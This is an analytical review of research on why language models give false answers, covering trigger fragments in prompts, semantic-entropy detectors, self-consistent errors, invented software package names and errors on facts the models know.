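In the preprint's main example, a user gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and asked for a summary in two or three sentences. GPT-4o described *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, one of the most cited papers in machine learning, but the link belongs to *Memory Networks*, by Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes. Sun and colleagues ran the test through OpenAI's programming interface without web search, so GPT-4o could not open the link and had to rely on memory.

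The number in an arXiv link begins with the year and month the paper appeared, here "1410" for October 2014. The digits after the point identify the paper within that month. SAT's fragment kept most of the address up to "1410", the point and the final "6", but dropped the three digits in between. The fragment therefore gives GPT-4o the paper's year and month but not enough to identify the paper.

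GPT-4o named the Adam paper in all four printed tests. In one, the link followed a sentence about a quirky cat jumping over the moon, with no request for a summary. In another, the link appeared among random words in several languages. Each text contained "1410" followed by a different number, so the model gave the same title for different addresses.

This fits the trigger explanation well. People cite the Adam paper so often that its address must appear many times in GPT-4o's training text. That address begins with "1412", for December 2014. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "1410" into "141" and "0", and would likewise split "1412" into "141" and "2". The two addresses therefore share nearly all of their opening tokens, which could make the model more likely to produce the Adam paper's title.

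The missing-facts explanation fits about equally well. A paper's number is arbitrary, and a model that can't recall which paper it belongs to may still know roughly when the paper appeared. Its best guess is then a famous paper from about that time. Sun and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-4o may also name the papers that introduced variational autoencoders (VAEs) or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2013 and 2014. If the answer varies among famous papers of the period, GPT-4o is at least somewhat uncertain. The addresses of the VAE and GAN papers also do not share the "141" token.

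Links from neighbouring months could help to separate the explanations. The number in a link from September 2014 begins with "1409", which would split into "140" and "9", and one from January 2015 begins with "1501". If GPT-4o names the Adam paper much less often for those months than for October, it is responding to the token "141". If it names the paper just as often, it is more likely guessing from the date or giving the same title for any arXiv link. Links from 2010 and 2020 would test the last possibility by measuring the base rate. One could also ask GPT-4o for the address of *Memory Networks*. A correct reply would show that it had learned the connection but failed to use it in the other direction.

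Whichever explanation is right, neither says why GPT-4o named a paper at all. It could have replied that it couldn't open the link.

### Co-occurrence in the training text

If a false answer comes from a learned association, the association should have a source in the training text. Sun and colleagues could check this for Olmo-7B in its public training text, Dolma. They searched about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For every fragment, they took the documents that contain it and computed the share in which the false output also occurs:

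share = P(fragment and false output in the document) / P(fragment in the document).

They then compared this share with the reproducibility score and found a correlation of 0.72, so a linear relationship with the share accounts for about half of the variation in the score (0.72² ≈ 0.52). This correlation is the study's best evidence that the errors are connected to the content of the training text.

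However, neither quantity corrects for how common the output is, and this could produce a correlation without any triggers. "Neptune" occurs in many documents that mention planets and in many of the model's answers about planets, whatever else the query contains. The title of an invented paper is rare in both. Pooling many such pairs gives a high correlation even if no fragment has a special connection to its output. Dividing both quantities by the output's base rate, as in the definition of Ψ, would reduce the problem.

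The co-occurrence measure is also loose, because a document counts even if "planets", "contains" and "letter" are hundreds of words apart. Longer fragments of uncommon tokens are less likely to match by accident.

The missing-facts explanation also predicts a correlation, because a model that fits its training text well should base its guesses on what is frequent there. If people called Marie in the training text were often born in France, "France" is a reasonable guess about an unknown Marie, and the model will make that guess more often when the link is stronger. Separating the explanations would require comparing the false answer with the true one. Sun and colleagues could have done this by also counting how often each fragment occurs in Dolma with the true answer, but their correlation covers only the false answers.

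### Missing comparisons

SAT's lead over the attribution methods is weaker evidence than it appears. SAT searches for fragments that make the false output frequent across altered prompts, which is also what the reproducibility score measures. The search uses near neighbours and the test uses four other fillers, so the score does show that the fragments work beyond the versions used to choose them. But attribution methods aim to explain an output in its original context, so SAT's higher score on this measure is unsurprising. A more informative comparison would use random fragments of the same length, or fragments chosen by a person who keeps only the words that state the question.

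Sun and colleagues report results with a quarter, half and three quarters of the query kept. These scores also need to be compared with the rate of false answers to the intact query, to show how much of the error each fragment preserves. A score of 46% means that the fragment keeps nearly all of the effect if the model answers the intact query falsely 50% of the time, but less than half of it if the model does so 100% of the time.

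Sun and colleagues call the fragments "causal subsequences" in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, but their test shows at most that a fragment is often enough to bring the false output back. They report no removal tests in the preprint, so they haven't shown that the model would have avoided the error without the fragment. They also don't report which answers replace the false one when part of the fragment is missing, so we can't tell from the results whether a trigger overrides a fact the model knows or only selects among guesses.

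Some of this information would take little extra computation to obtain. The search already runs the model on 512 versions of each prompt, and many of those versions lack at least one token of the final fragment. Counting how often the false output appears in these versions would give an approximate base rate, and the other answers would show what replaced it. However, replacing a token with a near neighbour often changes the question, as when "born" becomes "died", so someone would have to set those versions aside.

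The preprint doesn't apply the same search to correct answers either. The "Anno Domini" example comes close to such a control by accident, because the string that returned in all four kinds of text was the correct meaning of "AD". The preprint also doesn't separate facts the model knows from facts it lacks. The senator task would be a good place to test this. A model that names a well-known senator from the right state who attended the wrong university may have ignored one condition of the question, much as Olmo-7B ignored "female" when it listed AI scientists. Asking the model directly where that senator studied would show whether it had the fact.

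Related work from 2026 tests other theories and other types of input. Hu and colleagues cite the tracing study but test their own account. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, by Li, Han and colleagues, examines models that receive the facts they need as a table or graph written out as text. The models still made errors, which the study attributes to systematic internal processes, including attention that concentrates on shortcuts, rather than to random noise. Because the prompt supplied the facts, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of those errors. This is an advantage over most HALoGEN prompts, where a model may give a false answer because a fragment misled it or because it never had the fact.

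## How well uncertainty predicts false answers

Sun and colleagues looked for triggers behind errors that a model had already repeated, so their results don't show how many errors repeat. If false answers are guesses, they should vary when the model answers the same question several times, and the amount of variation should help predict which answers are false. Most research on predicting false answers this way aims to build hallucination detectors, but it is also relevant to why models hallucinate.

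### Measuring how much answers scatter

Comparing answers word for word overstates the scatter, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like two different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that avoids this, semantic entropy, and presented it in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with only the random seed changing.
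2. A second model groups the answers that entail each other, which means that each must be true if the other is. It reads them in the context of the question, so the single word "Paris" can entail a full sentence.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each group. In a simpler version, p is just the share of the ten answers that fall into the group. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a developer doesn't release token probabilities.

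Suppose that a model says ten times that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. There is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Now suppose that four answers name Portland, three Cleveland, two Denver and one Boston. The four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 1.28. Ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value that ten samples can produce. (These values use natural logarithms. In bits, 1.28 is 1.85.)

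The result depends on how strictly the second model groups the answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The second model put these answers in separate groups because the date entails the year but not vice versa, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

The sampling can also hide uncertainty. At each step, Farquhar and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to cover 90% of the probability. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.92 and "Honolulu" 0.08, and each is a single token, it will answer "Chicago" all ten times.

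### What the detection scores show

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Across five sets of questions and six models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are several generations old.

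This success doesn't show that most errors are arbitrary, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. These are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude systematic reasoning failures and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception, and attribute both to different mechanisms.

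"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" nevertheless infers that confabulations are "a principal category" of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that reads the model's internal state and could in principle detect errors of any kind. But that classifier was simple and learned from 400 examples per set of questions, so its low score (0.687) may only mean that it was a weak detector.

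The AUROC itself gives somewhat better evidence. An error that never varies has an entropy of zero, so it can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half. An average of 0.79 therefore means that at least 58% of the errors varied at least once in ten samples. Varying once is a low standard, though. If eight samples wrongly name Chicago and the other two name two other cities, the entropy is 0.64, and the detector will rank the answer below a correct one that never varies, even though one falsehood clearly dominates. The questions were also atypical. Three of the sets normally come with passages or other supporting material, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld context passages to make the questions harder and induce confabulations.

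Farquhar and colleagues also attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, but variation in a model's answers doesn't establish that cause. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. The model may be guessing between two similar names, or it may have learned the right one but not produce it reliably, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

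More recent tests on small models give mixed results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored as follows:

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Life sciences (BioASQ) | Medicine (MedicalQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Llama answered 64% of the trivia questions correctly but only 22% of the medical ones. The detector scored lowest on medicine for all three models, though one might expect it to work best where a model knows least if ignorance reliably made answers vary. Many of the medical errors may be stable, with the model repeating the same wrong answer. Alternatively, the few correct answers may be uncertain too, some of them lucky guesses, and so would be hard to distinguish from the errors. On the medical questions, semantic entropy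 did no better for Llama than the probability of the answer's exact wording.

### Errors that stay the same

*Too Consistent to Detect* shows where such detectors fail by testing them separately on errors that vary between samples and on self-consistent errors, which recur in all fifteen. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ.

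| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's score is almost entirely due to how the study sorts the errors. Self-consistent errors have zero entropy by definition, so a score much above 0.5 is hardly possible. The other two rows are more informative because neither detector compares repeated answers. A model tends to give self-consistent errors nearly as high a probability as correct answers, and it is also worse at identifying these errors as false when asked directly. Detectors that read the model's internal state also lost accuracy, but less.

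The study also counts both kinds of error in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more. This fits the idea that larger models have fewer gaps in their knowledge to fill by guessing, while some other cause of error remains. But the self-consistent errors may not be on the same questions, since a larger model may correctly answer some that a smaller model got consistently wrong, and settle on one false answer to others where the smaller model's answers varied.

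Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is some evidence against the idea that such errors come mainly from associations common in web text, since models trained on similar text should then share them often. But the Llama model is five times as large, so it may share fewer errors because it knows more of the answers.

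### How a learned correlation defeats detectors

Sorting errors by how often they recur doesn't explain why they recur. Wang and colleagues instead controlled the strength of an association and measured how well detectors worked. They used invented people, like those in their experiment on abstaining, whose surnames predict attributes such as birth city with strength ρ, and raised only ρ.

Wang and colleagues tested several detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer. Two others measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities, one over short stretches of the answer. Another uses the model's attention, and a linear probe uses its internal state. Some of these worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most of them were unreliable. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B, which had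 already been pretrained on ordinary text, on the invented people.

These results need careful reading because a strong correlation also makes the model's guesses more accurate. At ρ = 0.9, the city associated with a surname is correct for about 90% of new people. A model that gives this city with 90% confidence is well calibrated, and most of its answers about people it has never read about are true. It will be wrong about the remaining 10%, whose names don't distinguish them from the others. The detector can't find these errors because the association makes the model confident even though it lacks the facts about those people.

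Wang and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about a much simpler model, kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points. The data has two regions. In one part of the first region, 99% of the labels are +1, and in the other part, 99% are −1. In the second region, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average label therefore has an absolute value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in each part of the first region and 0 in the second.

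The theorem concerns models that fit every training point exactly and still generalise well. With enough data, such a model's output for a new point comes close to ±0.98 or more in the region with the correlation, and close to 0 in the coin-flip region, which lacks it. The size of the output serves as the model's confidence. In the coin-flip region, a detector can easily tell memorised points from new ones, because memorised points have outputs of ±1. In the region with the correlation, both kinds of point pass any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98.

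This gives a neat account of how one model can be visibly uncertain about some unknown facts and confident about others. But the theorem's definition of hallucination includes every confident prediction about an unseen point, even though 99% of those predictions are correct. The theorem proves that confidence can't reveal whether the model has seen a fact, but it doesn't prove that confidence can't predict errors.

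Nobody knows how strong each association is for the real questions from SimpleQA, so Wang and colleagues used overlap in Wikipedia articles as a substitute. The overlap is the share of articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer, out of all articles that mention either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. With more overlap, GPT-5 and the other models repeated their answers more often and rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues report that this happens even when the answers are wrong.

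Wang and colleagues could also run the other detectors on two models with public parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. All of these detectors became less accurate as the overlap increased, and most performed barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This extends the laboratory result to models of a realistic size, but here the overlap was observed, not controlled.

The measure also gives low scores to some of the associations that matter most. If Obama appeared in 50,000 articles and Chicago in 200,000, with 5,000 in common, their overlap would be about 2%. Two obscure names that appear in the same three articles and nowhere else would have an overlap of 100%. The group with the most overlap may therefore contain many narrow facts about little-known people and places, and comparatively few errors like "Chicago".

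### Invented software packages

Programming is a good test of how often errors recur, because a program can check many of the answers. Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it.

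Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The share that did not exist averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source models.

To test whether these errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took a random sample of 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. They used Python prompts and four models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The same false name returned in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. It returned more than once in 58% of cases, so it returned exactly once in about 3% and two to nine times in 15%.

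Because the prompts were chosen at random, these figures describe ordinary errors of this type. The two peaks look like a mixture of two kinds of error, one that the model makes almost every time and one that it makes only rarely. If every invented name instead had a 50% chance of reappearing, only about one in a thousand would reappear all ten times, and about as many would never reappear.

Other tests support the view that most of these names don't come from sampling unlikely tokens by chance. Spracklen and colleagues tried sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens, and the share of invented names rose slightly. In tests of eight models for *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of Python package names were false under ordinary sampling and 19.3% under greedy decoding. The false name was evidently the model's first choice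 in many cases, but greedy decoding doesn't show how probable it was. A name with a probability of 0.1 can be the first choice if every alternative is less likely.

In the earlier study, all four models invented more names as temperature rose, and at the highest setting GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the names it gave. High temperature adds errors by making unlikely tokens more common, which is compatible with other errors occurring at any temperature.

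### Newer evidence on recurring names

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found even less variation with temperature. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus on Rust, a less common programming language whose packages are called crates. By their count, about 22% of the crate names in the models' code did not exist, and temperature had no significant effect on this rate. Almost half of the false names were parts of Rust's standard library that the models seemed to treat as separate crates, and most of the others differed from a real crate's name by at most five characters. The researchers conclude that models distort real names instead of inventing names at random.

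Much of this pattern may come from the program that counted the false names. Five of the ten most common ones are "trefcell", "tu32", "ttcplistener", "thashset" and "tpoll". They look like the Rust names RefCell, u32, TcpListener, HashSet and Poll with a stray "t" in front, perhaps from a misread tab character. Another of the ten, "thread", is a valid way to start a line of Rust once the code has imported that part of the standard library. If the counting program misreads correct code, the apparent errors would also look the same at every temperature. The study is therefore weak evidence about how models make mistakes.

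The most careful count of invented package names so far is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov ran the prompts of Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He checked every suspicious name against the live registries and excluded correct code that used a different name for a real package. An earlier version of the paper had counted such code as false, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they gave, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024.

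Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so his results measure recurrence across models and don't update the figure of 43%. All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different false names in the study but account for about 42% of the times a model gave a false name. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of false names were each given by only one model. The two findings are compatible, because a few shared names can account for a large part of the errors even if most names are given by only one model.

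Five separately trained models would almost never agree on so many names if each picked at random from all plausible package names. Churilov suggests that the models may all have learned a package's informal name from tutorials and forum posts, or that they may extend a common naming convention to a package that doesn't follow it. Both are learned associations, though a well-informed person would also guess by extending the convention.

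### Why a repeated guess is still a guess

Getting the same false answer on every run rules out random guessing in the ordinary sense. If a model chose evenly among twenty plausible names on each run, the chance of a particular name appearing ten times in a row would be about one in ten trillion. A name needs a probability of about 0.93 on each run to have an even chance of appearing in all ten.

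A model that lacks a fact can still strongly favour one answer and give it repeatedly. For example, many Python packages have names that combine "py" with the name of the service they connect to. A model that has no information about a package for some weather service could apply this pattern every time and produce the same false name.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) argues that package hallucinations are "not simply caused by a lack of package knowledge". In its example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather centre, and recommended two real packages, "cffi" and "iris", alongside the false names "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr". But a model can know that "iris" exists without knowing whether "ecmwfr" does, so the example is compatible with a gap in its knowledge. There is a real package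 called ecmwfr, but it is for another programming language, R. The model probably learned the name from text about the weather centre and offered it for the wrong language.

Spracklen and colleagues offer better evidence that models have some of the relevant knowledge. They gave models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four models correctly judged more than 75% of the names they had generated, so they could often recognise that a name they had recommended was false. However, a model could do fairly well just by accepting names it has often seen, and the published accuracy doesn't separate names that a model produced repeatedly from those it produced once. If models also reject the invented names they produce every time, those errors would resemble the confident mistakes that models make about facts they know.

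Rerunning the same prompt can't show whether a trigger pattern or uncertainty causes a hallucination, because every possible trigger stays in the prompt. A more informative test would be to add a suspected trigger word, such as "ECMWF", to unrelated tasks or remove it from the original prompt.

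## False answers to questions the model can answer

A model that gives the same false answer on every run may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. Researchers can separate these cases by starting from facts that the model has already stated correctly. If the model correctly answers "Honolulu" to one wording of a question but answers "Chicago" to another, the second answer is a known-fact error, meaning a false answer that a missing fact doesn't explain.

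### Six right answers, then a wrong one

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) looked for errors on facts the model knows, using two prompts. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extended the search to dozens of prompts. Both use a test from Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, in which a fact counts as known if all six of the model's answers are right and unknown if none are.

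In the October study, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The study classed about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and one third of the Natural Questions answers as known to the models. Fewer than 6% of the facts fell between known and unknown, partly because the study sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely answer. If the right answer had a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 and there was only one alternative, all five answers sampled at 0.5 would be right about 43% of the time. The known facts therefore include some that the model is fairly uncertain about.

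The researchers then put each known question into new prompts of four kinds:

- Truthful prompts tell the model to be accurate.
- Persona prompts imitate a particular kind of speaker, such as a hesitant one.
- The Alice-Bob prompt describes two students taking a hard test. The weaker one answers, and he only needs to pass. It contains deliberate typing errors.
- Realistic prompts resemble what ordinary users write. Human raters found them significantly more neutral than prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

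The table shows how often, in per cent, the models gave a false answer to a question they had passed.

| Model | Questions | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
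| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The models made errors even when the prompt asked for accuracy. With such a prompt, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Both the correct and the false answers came from greedy decoding, so the change in prompt caused these errors, not random sampling. The added instruction may not have been the cause, however, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

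An instruction to be truthful has no obvious connection with Arctic foxes, so it is unlikely to trigger that answer. More plausibly, the words "animal" and "Greenland" make both animals likely answers, with probabilities so close that any change to the prompt can change which one the model gives. The results show that a model can know a fact and still fail to output it, but they don't identify a part of the input that triggers the false answer.

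Known-fact errors were also a small part of all errors. Mistral could answer 64.6% of TriviaQA questions, but with realistic prompts it got 4.9% of those wrong, or 3.2% of all the questions. It gave no right answer to another 31.8%. If it also gets those wrong with the realistic prompts, known-fact errors make up about 9% of its errors. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives about 4%. These small models have many gaps in their knowledge, so the share could be much higher for a model with fewer gaps.

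### Four classes of error

Simhi and colleagues classify errors by whether the model has the fact and whether it is certain of its answer:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The names in the bottom row can be misleading. An "uninformed guess" is a false answer the model gives with high certainty, and "informed hedging" means the model lacks the fact and is uncertain.

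They measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. Each measure needs a cutoff between certain and uncertain answers. They choose the value T that minimises

(false answers with certainty above T) + (correct answers with certainty below T),

using equal numbers of false and correct answers. In the natural proportions, false answers are rare, so the cutoff would be lower and more of them would count as certain.

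Between 9% and 43% of errors on facts the model knew were above the confidence cutoff, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Measured by first-token probability, Mistral's share was 39.6% on Natural Questions and 17.6% on TriviaQA. Given its error rates on realistic prompts, Mistral made confident errors on roughly 4% of the Natural Questions items it knew and fewer than 1% of the TriviaQA items it knew.

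The other 57% to 91% of known-fact errors were below the cutoff, so most known-fact errors came with some uncertainty. One would expect such errors from a model that only slightly favours "Honolulu" over "Chicago", because a small change in the prompt can reverse their order. Output uncertainty can help explain an error like this, but missing knowledge can't, because the model knows the fact.

Some answers above the cutoff are also not very certain. In one case in the February paper, the cutoff for Mistral was a probability of 0.5, so an answer with a probability of 0.55 would count as certain. Any cutoff also leaves some errors on the wrong side unless the certainty of false and correct answers never overlaps. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions is a better example of certain errors. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of its known-fact errors had a probability of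 0.9 or more.

Confident errors on known facts also tend to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues used two groups of prompts and divided the number of questions that produced such an error in both groups by the number that did so in at least one. For Mistral on Natural Questions, this overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for random selections of its known-fact errors. For Llama, the figures were 26% and 5%. Random fluctuation between prompts would not produce such a difference, so something about these questions causes the model to answer wrongly.

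Whatever causes these errors, it differs between models. Among facts that two models both knew, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. Two models that erred independently on 5% to 10% of the facts would overlap by about 3% to 5%, so some of the errors probably have a common cause. But as with self-consistent errors, the models share too few errors for associations common across the web to be the main source.

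### Steering the models back to the right answer

To check whether their test separates known facts from unknown ones, Simhi and colleagues altered the models' internal activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the vectors for correct answers (F) and those for false ones (H), and added a multiple of the difference to the current vector E:

E′ = E + α(F − H).

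The number α sets the strength of the change. They made this change in the 48 attention heads whose activations best distinguished correct answers from false ones. This method, called steering, gives the model no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right fact.

Steering corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts, but fewer than 8% of errors on unknown facts. On TriviaQA, the ranges were 13–21% and 5–7%. The test for knowledge therefore identifies a real difference between the two groups. But steering could have produced this difference without restoring a stored fact. If the right answer is the model's second choice, many disturbances could move it into first place, and right answers are probably second choices more often when the model has given them before. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the steering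 vector's direction.

About four fifths of the known-fact errors remained after steering, although the models had previously answered all of those questions correctly. Failing to recover an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. Steering also produced a few correct answers on supposedly unknown facts, which could be luck or could mean that the test missed some knowledge. Simhi and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to detect what a model knows.

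### Choosing between two similar scientists

The tests so far used small models. Hu and colleagues tested much more capable ones with TrapQA, which they published in July 2026 to examine their theory that common associations outweigh a decisive detail. One part has 2,925 questions, each asking which of two scientists fits a description. They chose pairs with very similar Wikipedia profiles, then had Gemini write a description that broadly fits both and add a fact that rules out one of them.

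In one example, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist and university teacher who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The right answer is Fermi. According to the proposed explanation, a model may still choose Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity that the association outweighs the word "not".

Each question comes with two yes/no questions, which the model answers in separate conversations. For this example, they would be "Did Einstein formulate special relativity?" and "Did Fermi formulate special relativity?" The correct answer is always "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a model that always says "no" gets exactly one right. A model that guessed randomly would get both wrong as often as both right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low thinking, got both wrong 25 times and both right 2,233 times, so random guessing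 explains very few of its successes. But a yes/no question only tests whether a model recognises a fact, which is easier than producing it.

The table gives results in per cent. The first column shows the error rate when the prompt contains only the two names, and the second shows the error rate when it includes both scientists' profiles. The remaining columns cover prompts with names only. "Known" means that the model answered both yes/no questions correctly.

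| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Questions with both facts known | Error rate, both known | Error rate, not both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90 | 0.17 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 39.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22 | 0.00 | 86.26 | 2.62 | 28.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23 | 3.38 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 41.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56 | 0.00 | 79.28 | 6.04 | 27.89 |
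| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50 | 0.00 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 19.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15 | 0.00 | 97.74 | 2.59 | 27.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76 | 0.00 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 34.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26 | 0.00 | 87.04 | 6.25 | 37.20 |

Error rates were lower in every case when the model knew both facts, but they were never zero. For Claude on low thinking, the rate fell by about half, from 39.74% to 18.99%. For DeepSeek without reasoning, knowing the facts made little difference, and its error rate of 34% was not far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

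Longer thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek most. When the models knew both facts, Claude's error rate fell from 19% to 3% and DeepSeek's from 34% to 6%. A model that writes out what each scientist did before choosing adds those facts to the text it is working from. The drop in errors therefore suggests that many of them came from failing to recall a known fact at the right moment. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models often fail to recall facts without written reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 improved only slightly with longer thinking, and Gemini did slightly worse.

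The models' reported confidence was often a poor indicator of whether an answer was wrong. On low thinking, GPT-5.2 averaged 84 out of 100 when it was wrong and 91 when it was right. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 in both cases. Gemini on low thinking had a much larger gap, averaging 76 when it was wrong and 97 when it was right.

### Why the share of errors with known facts misleads

Hu and colleagues also report the share of models' errors that were on questions for which they knew both facts. Gemini on low thinking had an error rate of 2% when it knew both facts and 19% when it didn't. Questions for which it knew both facts still accounted for 78% of its errors, because they made up 97% of all questions. If knowledge made no difference, they would have accounted for 97% of its errors too.

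This share also rises as models learn more. Claude on low thinking knew both facts for 76% of the questions. It got 18.99% of those wrong, and 39.74% of the rest. If it had known both facts for 97% of the questions, with the same two error rates, the share of its errors with both facts known would have risen from 61% to 94%. It would have been no worse at using what it knows. A high share therefore shows mainly that few facts are missing. The error rate on questions with known facts better measures how often a model fails to use them.

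### What the profiles change

When the prompt included both profiles, no model erred on more than 3.38% of the questions, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. So the models could compare two scientists and interpret the decisive detail when given the facts, but had difficulty recalling those facts.

This result is some evidence against the view that associations from training simply override the prompt. Adding a profile doesn't change what the model learned about Einstein and relativity, so a strong association should still cause some errors. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of strong shortcuts in this condition, but the names and the question are the same. More plausibly, an association can override a fact that the model recalls weakly, but seldom one written in the prompt.

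The profiles may also hide errors in the questions. A Wikipedia-based profile can leave out an award or a university. If a question then assumes that the person never won that award or attended that university, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, and it will switch to the expected answer when shown the profile. All eight configurations missed the same ten questions. Hu and colleagues take this as support for a shared shortcut, but faulty questions would have the same effect. One of the ten is about political office, and its expected answer is Joseph-Louis Lagrange rather than François Arago. Lagrange sat in Napoleon's Senate, so the question may be faulty, depending on its exact wording.

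The yes/no questions provide some protection against gaps in the profile. If a model knows of an award missing from the profile, its yes/no answer about that award should also differ from the expected one, so the question won't be counted among those where the model knows both facts. The error rates for known facts are therefore more trustworthy than the overall error rates. Comparisons between models are less trustworthy, because Gemini wrote the questions and also made the fewest errors on them.

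### The more famous candidate

If frequent names attract false answers, models should err more often when the wrong scientist is more famous than the correct one. Hu and colleagues tested this with a fame score that combines the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions.

All eight configurations erred less often when the wrong candidate was more famous. Claude on low thinking erred on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the rest. For GPT-5.2 on high thinking, the rates were 8.2% and 13.5%. GPT-5.2 also erred less often when at least one of the two candidates was in the top 1% by fame, with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 10.9% otherwise.

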